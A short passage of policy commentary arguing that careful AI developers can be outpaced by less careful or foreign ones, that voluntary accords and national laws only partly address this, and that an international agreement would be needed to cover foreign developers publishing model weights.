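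Careful developers may also fall behind those that ignore the rules or operate elsewhere. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause, and the voluntary accord doesn't solve the problem because companies can decline to sign. A law that applied to every large developer selling in the same market would largely solve it there, because each would face the same delay. But the law would not reach a foreign developer that publishes its model weights. Without an international agreement covering such developers, governments' rules would slow down the companies they can reach while a less careful one catches up.
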